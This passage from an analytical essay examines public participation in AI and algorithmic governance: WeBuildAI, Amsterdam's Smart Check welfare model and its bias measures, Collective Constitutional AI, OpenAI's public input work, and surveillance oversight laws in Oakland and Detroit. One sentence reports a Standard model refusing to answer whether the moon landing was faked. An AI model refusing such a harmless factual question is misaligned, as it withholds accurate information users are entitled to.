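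Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts all use it. They argue that this is a form of coercion, even if no single system forces anyone to do anything. They add that developers build values into a system, for instance when deciding what counts as fair, so its effects cannot all come from the society around it.

Their definition of coercion is so broad that it would cover electricity, yet few people would demand a citizens' jury on the design of electrical transformers. But a welfare office's fraud model can be called coercive without that definition. Himmelreich accepts that government is coercive, and a claimant who depends on the office for her rent also has to accept its fraud model. For most of the public systems that cause concern, the dispute is therefore about his second objection, whether existing institutions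 are enough.

An elected council has more legitimacy than 30 volunteers to decide which ethical risks to accept, and voters can remove it. But Rotterdam's auditors found that officials had been making these decisions without the elected politicians. A jury cannot fix that on its own, and might make it worse by giving officials another set of recommendations to read. It could help if it reported to the council, and the council had to debate and vote on the report. That would also improve the quality of administration in the way Himmelreich wants.

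The British juries lend some support to his point about moral short-sightedness, since the lottery comparison overlooked the patients who did not get a kidney. Better witnesses would have helped with this oversight, though, and the survey of doctors suggests that experts have blind spots too. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They grant that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks, but advise against dismissing it too early.

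The most practical objection is the amount of people's time that juries take. Dutch central government organisations reported 433 AI systems, and a British-style jury of 18 for each would require almost 7,800 people to give up a week. Some of the juries would also contradict each other, as the two British ones did on job screening. Authorities would do better to use juries only for rules that cover many systems, such as how many wrongful fraud accusations are acceptable for each real fraud detected, or whether to score welfare claimants at all. Auditors could then check individual systems against those rules.

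Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that much of the enthusiasm for participation is superficial. They say participation needs legal "teeth", including the option to refuse a system before anyone builds it. The British jurors had no such option on their ballot, and the Australians could have recommended refusal but could not have enforced it.

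## Public input into the design and training of AI systems

A citizens' jury makes recommendations, and others must decide how a system should follow them. Some developers instead build people's judgements directly into the system, by turning their choices into a formula or their written rules into training material. The participants can then influence thousands of later decisions, if the formula or training material reflects their judgements accurately and the organisation uses the result.

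### Models of people's priorities

*WeBuildAI* (2019) describes a system for allocating food donations that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of 412 Food Rescue. The Pittsburgh charity sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to these organisations. People may disagree about where a donation should go, because a volunteer may want a short drive while a recipient organisation may want more food to reach the poorest areas.

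Each WeBuildAI participant made a model of their own priorities, for example by repeatedly choosing between two possible recipients until a program could predict their choices. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the recipients. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes how WeBuildAI combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which awards points for each position. If five models rank three recipients, each ranking gives two points to the recipient in first place, one to the second and none to the last.

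| Ranking | Shelter | School | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models: shelter, school, pantry | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two models: school, pantry, shelter | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The school gets the food, although three of the five models rank the shelter first. That is a reasonable compromise, because no model ranks the school last. But if the pantry is closed that day and left off the list, the shelter beats the school by three points to two. Whoever draws up the list of recipients can therefore change the result without changing anyone's priorities.

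Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the new system distributed food more fairly. Building it also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff made decisions. *The Right to AI* cites WeBuildAI as evidence that people trust a system more when they understand how and why it uses certain data.

Designing a system with people is much harder when its purpose is to decide which of them to investigate than it is in food rescue, where everyone involved wants the food delivered.

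### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam began designing such a system, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers were sending suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted software to choose the applications instead, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

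Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. The main story is available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the statistical work is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam was proud of its code and documents and handed them over at once, whereas Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get such material in other investigations.

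The city had chosen an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. This lets a reader see how much an applicant's assets or number of past addresses contributed to the score. Smart Check used 15 inputs and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

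The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, but they normally flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. The labels were also partly subjective, as the city admitted, so the model could learn the caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise.

### Four measures of the same bias

To test for bias, the city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of Western nationals.

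Whether a model is biased depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports worked out four common measures for the original model:

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many did nothing to justify it? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
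| False positive rate | Of those with nothing to investigate, how many does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants fare worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them are more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

That sounds fair, but it doesn't give innocent people in each group the same protection. The last two measures are linked:

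$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{false positive share}}{\text{share of the group with nothing to investigate}}$$

The figures in the table imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 percent of the others. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15 percent in both groups, an innocent Dutch applicant would have had a 28 percent chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37 percent chance. The city could have equalised those chances instead, but then the false positive shares would have differed, because no adjustment satisfies both definitions when the groups' underlying rates differ. The underlying rates here come from caseworkers' judgements, which may be biased.

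The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among cases that deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. This almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

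The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which authorities rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. This comparison is the right test for any such system, because the officials who would otherwise make the decisions are usually biased too.

### The council that said no

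Amsterdam's Participation Council is a committee of 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients' interests. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and met with it twice more. Members wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s.

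The city responded to their objections by cutting the number of inputs and removing some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The council then stopped taking part.

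The council's argument has some force even if the model is accurate. If 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags one in ten honest applicants will flag 121 people, 97 of them honest. Smart Check was also looking for serious errors, so a larger share of its flags could be worth following up. Still, a bias test cannot show whether the benefits justified putting every applicant through the system, which is what the council was asking.

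The city went ahead with the project, which its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never agree because there was "too much emotion" in it. He may have been right, but people who have lived under a suspicious welfare office have good reason to be emotional about a new way of singling them out. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, reached much the same conclusion as the council in February 2023.

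### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every incoming application, and this time investigators acted on its flags. The reweighted model now erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and those prompted by the model were hardly more likely to find an error than those the caseworkers had started.

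The extra investigations arose because the model had learned from files in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias. No one could say whether caseworkers would have done better that summer, because the model had completely replaced their screening.

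In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving Smart Check. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. None of them prevented a pilot in which real applicants faced needless investigations. The city could have reduced that harm by letting the model score live applications while caseworkers continued to decide whom to investigate. This would also have provided the missing comparison between the model's scores and caseworkers' decisions.

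### What explanation and participation contributed

Because the model was interpretable, people could argue about its inputs. People can object to the use of age once they know it is an input, and reporters could invent an applicant and see how each characteristic affected her score. This is an advantage over the black-box model in the Dutch childcare scandal.

Nobody could have found the bias by reading the formula, because nationality was not an input and the model had no curve for it. To discover that more of the errors fell on foreigners, the city had to investigate flagged applicants, record who they were and count. The city used the reweighted model in both the successful test and the failed pilot, so an explanation of the formula would have sounded equally good each time, even though the bias reversed between them.

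Participation improved the choice of inputs and raised the most important question, whether to have the system at all, before it had flagged anyone. But the council did not stop Smart Check. The city abandoned it 20 months after the council's letter, and the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the decision to the biases that remained in the pilot. The developers knew they would lose the project if they could not correct the bias. If the pilot had met the city's targets, Amsterdam would probably have kept the system despite the council's objection.

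The model was stopped by an organisation that measured results on real people and was prepared to act on them. De Koning later told the reporters that the city had wanted to see whether the model worked and had not been determined to continue regardless. Few authorities in this field have done the same. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

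After the city stopped using the model, caseworkers went back to screening applicants, and needless investigations continued. The caseworkers' own errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. The project had produced unusually good evidence about the caseworkers' screening as well, which the city could use to improve that process.

### From public votes to a written constitution

Language models answer questions on almost any subject, so their developers cannot ask the public to choose an outcome for each case. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public for general rules instead. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) described what they believed was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public.

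They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. The experiment went as follows:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race. The researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because such people had given poor-quality answers in earlier trials.
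2. Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements. They agreed, disagreed or passed, and could add statements of their own after voting on 30. The researchers supplied 21 to start with, and participants eventually cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, unclear or irrelevant, leaving 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything.
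4. Polis sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. The researchers ranked the statements by how well both groups liked them and kept the best, until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution contained.
5. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.
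6. They trained one model on this Public constitution and another on Anthropic's Standard one, keeping everything else the same.

In the fourth step, the score for a statement $s$ is the product of the groups' estimated rates of agreement:

$$\text{consensus}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

If 80 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The cut-off in the experiment was about 0.723, so this statement would have failed, although a simple majority vote would have accepted it. A statement with 90 percent agreement in one group and 80 percent in the other would also have narrowly failed, with a score of 0.72. To be included, a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 percent of each group.

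*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that Polis has identified as a separate group, but not one scattered across both groups. Suppose disabled people make up 5 percent of each group and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, so the statement easily qualifies. The score also depends on the number of groups. If 86 percent of each group agree, the score is 0.74 with two groups, which is enough, but only 0.64 with three, which is not.

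Requiring consensus also removed difficult subjects. The researchers had deliberately offered two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other individual liberty above collective welfare. The final constitution includes neither, and omits their statement that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. The remaining principles are mostly uncontroversial, such as being friendly, truthful and helpful. The researchers found little polarisation in the votes and suggested that public participation might transcend partisan divides. Even if it does, people who all want a model to be fair can still disagree about what fairness requires, as Amsterdam's four measures show.

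### How much the public's rules changed

About half the ideas in the Public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid.

The two models performed almost equally on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with an especially large improvement for disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the Standard model for harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons.

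The models also differed in when they declined to answer. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained at length why it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The Public model declined more often to give political opinions, so its answers matched those of American political groups slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Public requests for impartiality may therefore make a model's answers less similar to those of every political group.

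Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model obeyed its constitution, so they could only show that it changed in roughly the expected direction. In early 2025, *C3AI* still reported that how far such a model follows a particular principle had not been investigated. The constitution also had no rule for conflicts between principles. Under one principle, the model should go along with the conversation "without filter", and under another it should avoid giving advice on unlawful acts. The participants never said which should take priority.

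The Public model was a research experiment, but the participants influenced a released model through one principle that Anthropic selected. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company reported adding a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this work.

### What AI companies do with public input

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found in 2023 that the public rarely influenced the design and training of AI systems. For *Going Public*, its researchers held 12 interviews with people working in commercial AI laboratories and other experts. The interviewees favoured public participation, but described it as expensive, scattered across their companies and difficult to apply to products without a defined use. The laboratories also had little incentive to be open about it. Members of the public who took part could not make decisions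 and had little lasting effect.

OpenAI has since made public input a more regular part of its work. Its public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reported a larger exercise with just over 1,000 participants in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec.

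OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The figure is hard to interpret because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings might match people's regardless of what the Model Spec contains.

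Researchers and another model used the disagreements to draft changes for OpenAI's internal reviewers. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), an unofficial summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. The summary also reports that the company declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite support from participants, because of the risk of large-scale targeted manipulation, and that it postponed allowing erotica for adults.

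A developer can reasonably refuse to adopt a preference that participants express. Someone who ranks one political message at a time has no reason to think about what happens when a campaign orders a million of them, and OpenAI acknowledged that participants had judged the answers without weighing such trade-offs. A citizens' jury could have heard evidence about these trade-offs and might still have disagreed with the company. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so they could not say whether it had understood them.

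Changing the document also does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes, but that released models do not yet fully follow the document and training may lag behind its updates. The August report identifies changes to the text but does not compare a released model's behaviour before and after them. Staff from across the company approve each update. Rules at the top of the document's hierarchy, which users cannot override, are the least likely to change in response to the public.

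OpenAI's researchers have also tried to record why people prefer one answer to another. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could write their own. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted the answer to avoid moral commentary, while others wanted it to discuss harm to women. The full dataset keeps both views, while a shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant opinions.

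Even the full dataset needs a rule for how much each person counts. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

$$\text{contribution}=\text{average rating}\times n^{1/4}$$

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one participant writes and rates at 10 also contributes 10, because nobody else saw it. This lets unusual views affect the score, but it also lets one enthusiast count as much as 16 moderate supporters. In a follow-up study, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose a model's behaviour and warn that a higher score is not always better.

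All these exercises concern how a model talks. The companies do not ask the public whether to release a more powerful model or how much risk is acceptable. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how company leaders and the US government settled these questions in private meetings in September 2026, while the leading laboratories were setting up a standards body they would fund themselves. Austin cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Huang and colleagues had warned that their method might distract from the need for public input into the governance of companies.

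### Participation as a "design fix"

The same pattern appears outside the large companies. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues distinguished four degrees of involvement: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. In most of the projects they examined, developers consulted people, typically asking about their preferences after deciding what to build.

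The best-known criticism of such projects is *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane and colleagues. They argue that a developer cannot repair an unjust system by adding a workshop, and that consultation may serve mainly to make the system look legitimate. They also point out that many people already participate without choosing to. For example, someone who identifies traffic lights in pictures to prove she is human may be labelling training data for a company without pay. Sloane and colleagues want developers to recognise such contributions as work, and to build long relationships with communities instead of consulting them once.

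Smart Check supports much of this. The council improved the list of inputs, and the city could then say that it had sought feedback from the people affected, although those people had asked it to stop. Technical progress will not solve the problem either. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* describes a system that combines components from different groups, but its developers say that they assembled and ran it themselves and that it does not put the contributors in charge.

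But participation does sometimes change things. It determined where the food went in Pittsburgh, and it removed age from a model that would otherwise have used it. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives Turkopticon as an example of participation that served the participants' own purposes. The tool lets low-paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform rate their employers.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a citizens' committee that used an algorithm to help distribute money to projects. The members first decided which kinds of benefit mattered, and the algorithm used those categories in its calculation. It extends a method that divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With 20 members and €100,000, each would have €5,000, so four members could fund a €20,000 project that the other 16 did not care about,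 whereas a majority vote might have given those four nothing. Afterwards every member received a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share, so they could check whether their vote had counted.

Participation had a direct effect in Pittsburgh and on the funding committee because participants' choices went into the calculation that distributed the food or money. In Amsterdam and at OpenAI, staff decided which suggestions to use. That may be unavoidable for a language model with hundreds of millions of users, but it is harder to justify for a city. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without visible results tires people out, and Amsterdam's council gave up after six months. Before the pilot, the city could have agreed with the council's members on the measure of fairness, the largest acceptable number of needless investigations, and the results that would end the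 project. Members who opposed scoring on principle might still have refused, but the others would have had a reason to stay and monitor the results.

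## Review boards and laws that let the public block a system

Amsterdam's Participation Council could ask the city to abandon Smart Check but could not force it to. In some American cities, the police may not buy a surveillance system until the elected council has heard from the public and approved the purchase. Campaigners call these rules community control over police surveillance (CCOPS) laws, and 25 jurisdictions had passed some version by 2021. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) compares Oakland, which has one of the strongest of these laws, with two places where the public had less power.

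| | Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Detroit, up to 2020 | Oakland, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Risk score for reports of child maltreatment | Face recognition for the police | Any surveillance technology the city wants |
| When the public entered | While the county was developing the score | Three years after the police signed the contract | Before the city buys |
| Who took part | Agencies, professionals and advocacy groups | Residents and civil rights groups | A commission of volunteers, and anyone who comments |
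| What they could do | Give their views | Testify before the council voted on renewal | Advise a council that must approve the purchase |

### Allegheny's meetings about families

Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone calls the child welfare hotline to report suspected maltreatment, the tool scores the family's risk from records the county already holds. A worker then decides whether to "screen in" the report, the county's term for having the agency investigate.

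The county prepared the tool with unusual care, holding a competitive tender, commissioning an outside ethical review and paying for evaluations of how the tool worked in practice. In its FAQ, it called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. According to the process evaluation, the people consulted were department staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no evidence in the documents they read that any affected family took part. Some parents may have attended without being recorded, but if so, the county kept no record of what they wanted.

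People at the meetings asked whether the tool would gather new data about families. Presenters replied that it would use only data the county already had. This is a good answer to someone worried about privacy, but not to a parent who thinks the county already knows too much about the poor. If one parent is treated for addiction at a public clinic and another at a private one, the county may have a record of only the first parent's treatment, so a model that uses only existing data can rate the first family as riskier.

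In a separate study, affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document in which the county accepted or rejected that objection. The ethical reviewers focused on accuracy and found it hard to imagine an ethical case against using the most accurate tool available.

The hotline workers seem to have corrected for some of the tool's faults. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the score alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity in screening rates between Black and white children. Workers reduced the disparity to 9 percent by looking at the whole case and allowing for what the model could not take into account. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with updated data from the county, and the main finding held (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic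 Decisions"*, 2022).

That comparison is between the workers and a hypothetical county that followed the score every time, so it does not show that introducing the tool made things worse for Black children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that screening rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after the county began using the tool. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment on such a tool that randomised whether child protection workers saw a family's score. Giving them the score reduced both harm to children and racial disparities.

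These results weaken the argument that parents should have had a veto. The tool also affects the children it is meant to protect, and they cannot speak at a public meeting. But the county could have asked parents which records misrepresent them, even without giving them a veto. Workers who know the answers might correct the score more often.

### Testimony against face recognition in Detroit

People affected by police face recognition in Detroit spoke about it repeatedly and on the record. Under a police programme called Project Green Light, shops, petrol stations and other businesses install cameras linked to the police. In 2017 the police department signed a contract with DataWorks Plus and began adding face recognition to the programme, without public input or a council vote.

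By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the technology at council hearings. On 29 September 2020, when the council was considering whether to renew the contract, the organiser Tawana Petty told members that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract, and Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool.

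Tate's reason did not answer Petty's objection, though many victims would probably agree with him. To answer her, the council would have needed figures on how often the software wrongly matched Black residents, or an argument for keeping a technology in a majority-Black city that other cities had rejected. Pandey and Saxena are right that, in this exchange, her criticism of racial surveillance was treated as one preference to weigh against another.

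The timing also worked against her, because the police had used the face recognition software for three years and council members who voted no would have been taking a tool away from detectives. The residents lost that vote, but in 2021 the council responded to their campaign with the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, which requires a report, public hearings and a vote before the city acquires a surveillance system.

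### Oakland's procedure

Oakland's law also grew out of a protest, this one against a surveillance centre planned for the city's port. The council created a Privacy Advisory Commission with nine seats, one for each of the seven council districts, one for the council member elected city-wide and one for the mayor. The commission drafted the surveillance ordinance with city staff over six monthly meetings and a public hearing (City of Oakland, 2017). The council adopted the law in May 2018.

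The amended text, in the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021), covers tools such as licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that monitors social media. The procedure works as follows:

1. Before a department applies for funding or invites proposals, it notifies the commission's chair, who puts the matter on the next agenda. The commission can support the idea, object, suggest changes or take no action.
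2. The department writes an impact report and a use policy. The report covers how the technology works, where the city would use it, what it costs, how it has performed elsewhere and whether its algorithm could be biased. It must also list the alternatives, including those that need no new technology, and explain why each is inadequate. The use policy is legally enforceable and specifies who may see the data, for what purposes and for how long.
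3. The commission reviews both documents in public and recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If it makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the council without one.
4. The council considers the recommendation and votes. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights and liberties are safeguarded.
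5. Each year the department reports how much data it collected, who received it, what residents complained about, any breaches or violations, the cost, and evidence on whether the technology works. The commission then advises the council to continue, change the policy or stop.

The list of alternatives matters most to people who oppose a system altogether. Allegheny County held its meetings about a tool it was already building, whereas an Oakland department has to explain at the start why it needs one. If the police want cameras to deter car theft, for instance, they must explain why better street lighting or more patrols would not be enough.

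The 2021 amendments go further by prohibiting the city from using face recognition and similar biometric surveillance, and from using algorithms to predict where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The council said it banned the prediction algorithms because arrest data can encode racist policing. Under the bans, residents do not have to defeat each new proposal separately, and a council that changes its mind has to repeal the ban in public.

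For everything else, the commission can only advise. On Arnstein's ladder, this advisory role is placation, because officials keep the right to decide. The council holds the binding power, and residents can block a system only by persuading its members.

### Emergencies, missing documents and empty seats

A department may use unapproved technology in "exigent circumstances". The ordinance defines these as a good-faith belief that an emergency requires the technology because someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or because evidence of a death or serious injury is about to be destroyed. Police officers make this judgement themselves, because an emergency leaves no time for a public meeting, and the commission can only examine it afterwards.

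In 2020 the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission reviewed two police drone flights made under this exception. Its chair, Brian Hofer, thought one of them broke the law. Another member pointed out that officers had been carrying out arrest warrants in an operation planned in advance, which could hardly be an emergency. She added that drones might be a legitimate way to protect people in such operations, once the department had a policy for them. The review exposed a doubtful use, but it came too late to prevent the flight.

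The commission also depends on the departments for its information. A lawsuit by the privacy group Secure Justice alleged that the police and the City Attorney's office had broken the ordinance by failing to give the commission documents it had requested. Pandey and Saxena partly blame staffing, because the nine volunteer commissioners had no full-time employee to obtain documents and press departments for answers. An algorithm register with full assessments would save the commissioners some of this work, but someone would still have to read the assessments and notice what was missing.

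Lately there have not even been nine volunteers. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September 2025 shows two vacant seats. By June 2026 the agenda listed only five commissioners, and the commission needs five for a quorum. All five attended that month, according to draft minutes from the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026). But if each of five members independently attends nine meetings out of ten, the chance that all of them come is

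$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

With nine equally reliable members, the chance of getting at least five is above 99.9 percent. A department can go ahead after 90 days without a recommendation, so a city can weaken the review by leaving seats empty, without amending the law.

### The licence plate cameras

The largest recent test of the procedure involved about 290 Flock Safety cameras, which use AI to read the number plates of passing vehicles. In 2025 the Oakland police sought a two-year, $2.25 million contract. They also wanted up to 40 cameras that can turn and zoom, and permission to connect private cameras to the system.

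That October the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal. Members worried about who would receive the data, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The police had shared camera data with federal agencies, and residents feared that immigration officers would use it. In November about 200 people signed up to speak at the council's Public Safety Committee, as KTVU reported in *Oakland committee votes down expansion of Flock cameras amid heated debate*. The speakers disagreed about whether the cameras made the city safer. The committee split 2–2, so the contract did not advance.

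The refusal lasted about a month. Another committee put the contract back on the agenda, and in December the full council approved it by 7–1. Hoodline (2025) reported that two commissioners had already resigned, frustrated that politicians were pressing ahead despite the commission's concerns. The police credited the cameras with arrests and pointed to a 42 percent fall in vehicle theft over the previous year. Thefts can fall for many reasons, so that figure alone does not show what the cameras contributed.

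The objections did affect some of the terms. Particle News reported in *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal* that the council banned sharing data with immigration authorities and required quarterly independent audits. It also ordered the city to seek competing bids within 18 months.

In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who follows the council said in August 2026 that the city had still not signed the contract, and that the police had confirmed this to him. Nobody he knew could explain why. He thought the existing cameras were probably running under an older agreement with the California Highway Patrol. The new cameras and private feeds had not arrived, but any protections that depended on the new contract may not have taken effect either. The council's vote gave officials permission to sign, but the ordinance doesn't require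 anyone to check whether they have.

Residents know the scale of the system only because of the annual report. The cameras recorded about 638 million number plates in 2025, or roughly 6,000 a day for each camera. By July 2026, people opposing a police request to search the data for more purposes were citing the figure in written comments to the council.

The commission also changed a smaller proposal. In April 2026 the police presented their annual report on Crime Tracer, software that searches several city databases at once. The report included a request to replace it with a product from another vendor, Peregrine. The minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) show that the commission voted 5–1 to recommend the report to the council without that request, and to require any new vendor to follow the existing use policy. The commission recognized that a report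 on the past year's software was the wrong place to seek approval for a new product.

At the same meeting, the members present unanimously supported the annual reports on a gunshot detector and two tools for phone investigations. The commission's vote against the camera proposal is more informative because, as these votes show, it does not object to everything the police want.

### Detroit's ordinance in court and in council

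Detroit's ordinance requires a department to publish a report on a surveillance technology at least 14 days before any of the required hearings. The council has to find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties and that the technology will not have a disparate impact on any community. These requirements gave the public little protection when city officials did not comply with them for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones and software that detects gunfire.

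The council's committee began discussing two ShotSpotter contracts in June 2022, one to extend the existing service and one to expand it. The police gave the council a report in September, but the public could not read it until 28 September, the day after the council approved the extension. The council approved the expansion on 11 October. Residents sued, and in October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals found that the city had repeatedly violated its own ordinance. In the majority opinion in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, Swartzle (2025) wrote that officials must not dismiss procedural safeguards "as mere technicalities".

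The judges nonetheless left the contracts in force. The terms did not appear to conflict with the ordinance, and the police had held meaningful public meetings. The majority doubted whether the law provided any remedy and sent that question back to the trial court. John Philo, a lawyer with the Sugar Law Center, which backed the case, told BridgeDetroit (2025) that this was a double standard, since a city risks losing its contract if it ignores competitive bidding rules but may face no penalty for ignoring public oversight rules. The residents won their ruling less than nine months before the expansion contract was due to expire in June 2026.

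The plaintiffs could sue only because some of them lived where the microphones were. Michigan law required them to show an interest different from that of the general public, and the sensors covered only parts of the city. One of the three judges dissented on this point (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2025). Under the majority's reasoning, a system that covered the whole city could be harder to challenge, because no resident could easily claim to be affected differently from the others. Residents might still be able to ask a court to declare that the law had been broken.

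In 2026 the police asked to extend ShotSpotter for nine months at a cost of about $2.1 million. This time the council had seven weeks to consider the request, from 12 May. Dailey (2026), in *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to extend gunshot detection tech*, reports that all three members of the safety committee opposed the extension. The full council approved it 5–4 on 30 June, the day the old contract expired, so refusing would have ended the service immediately.

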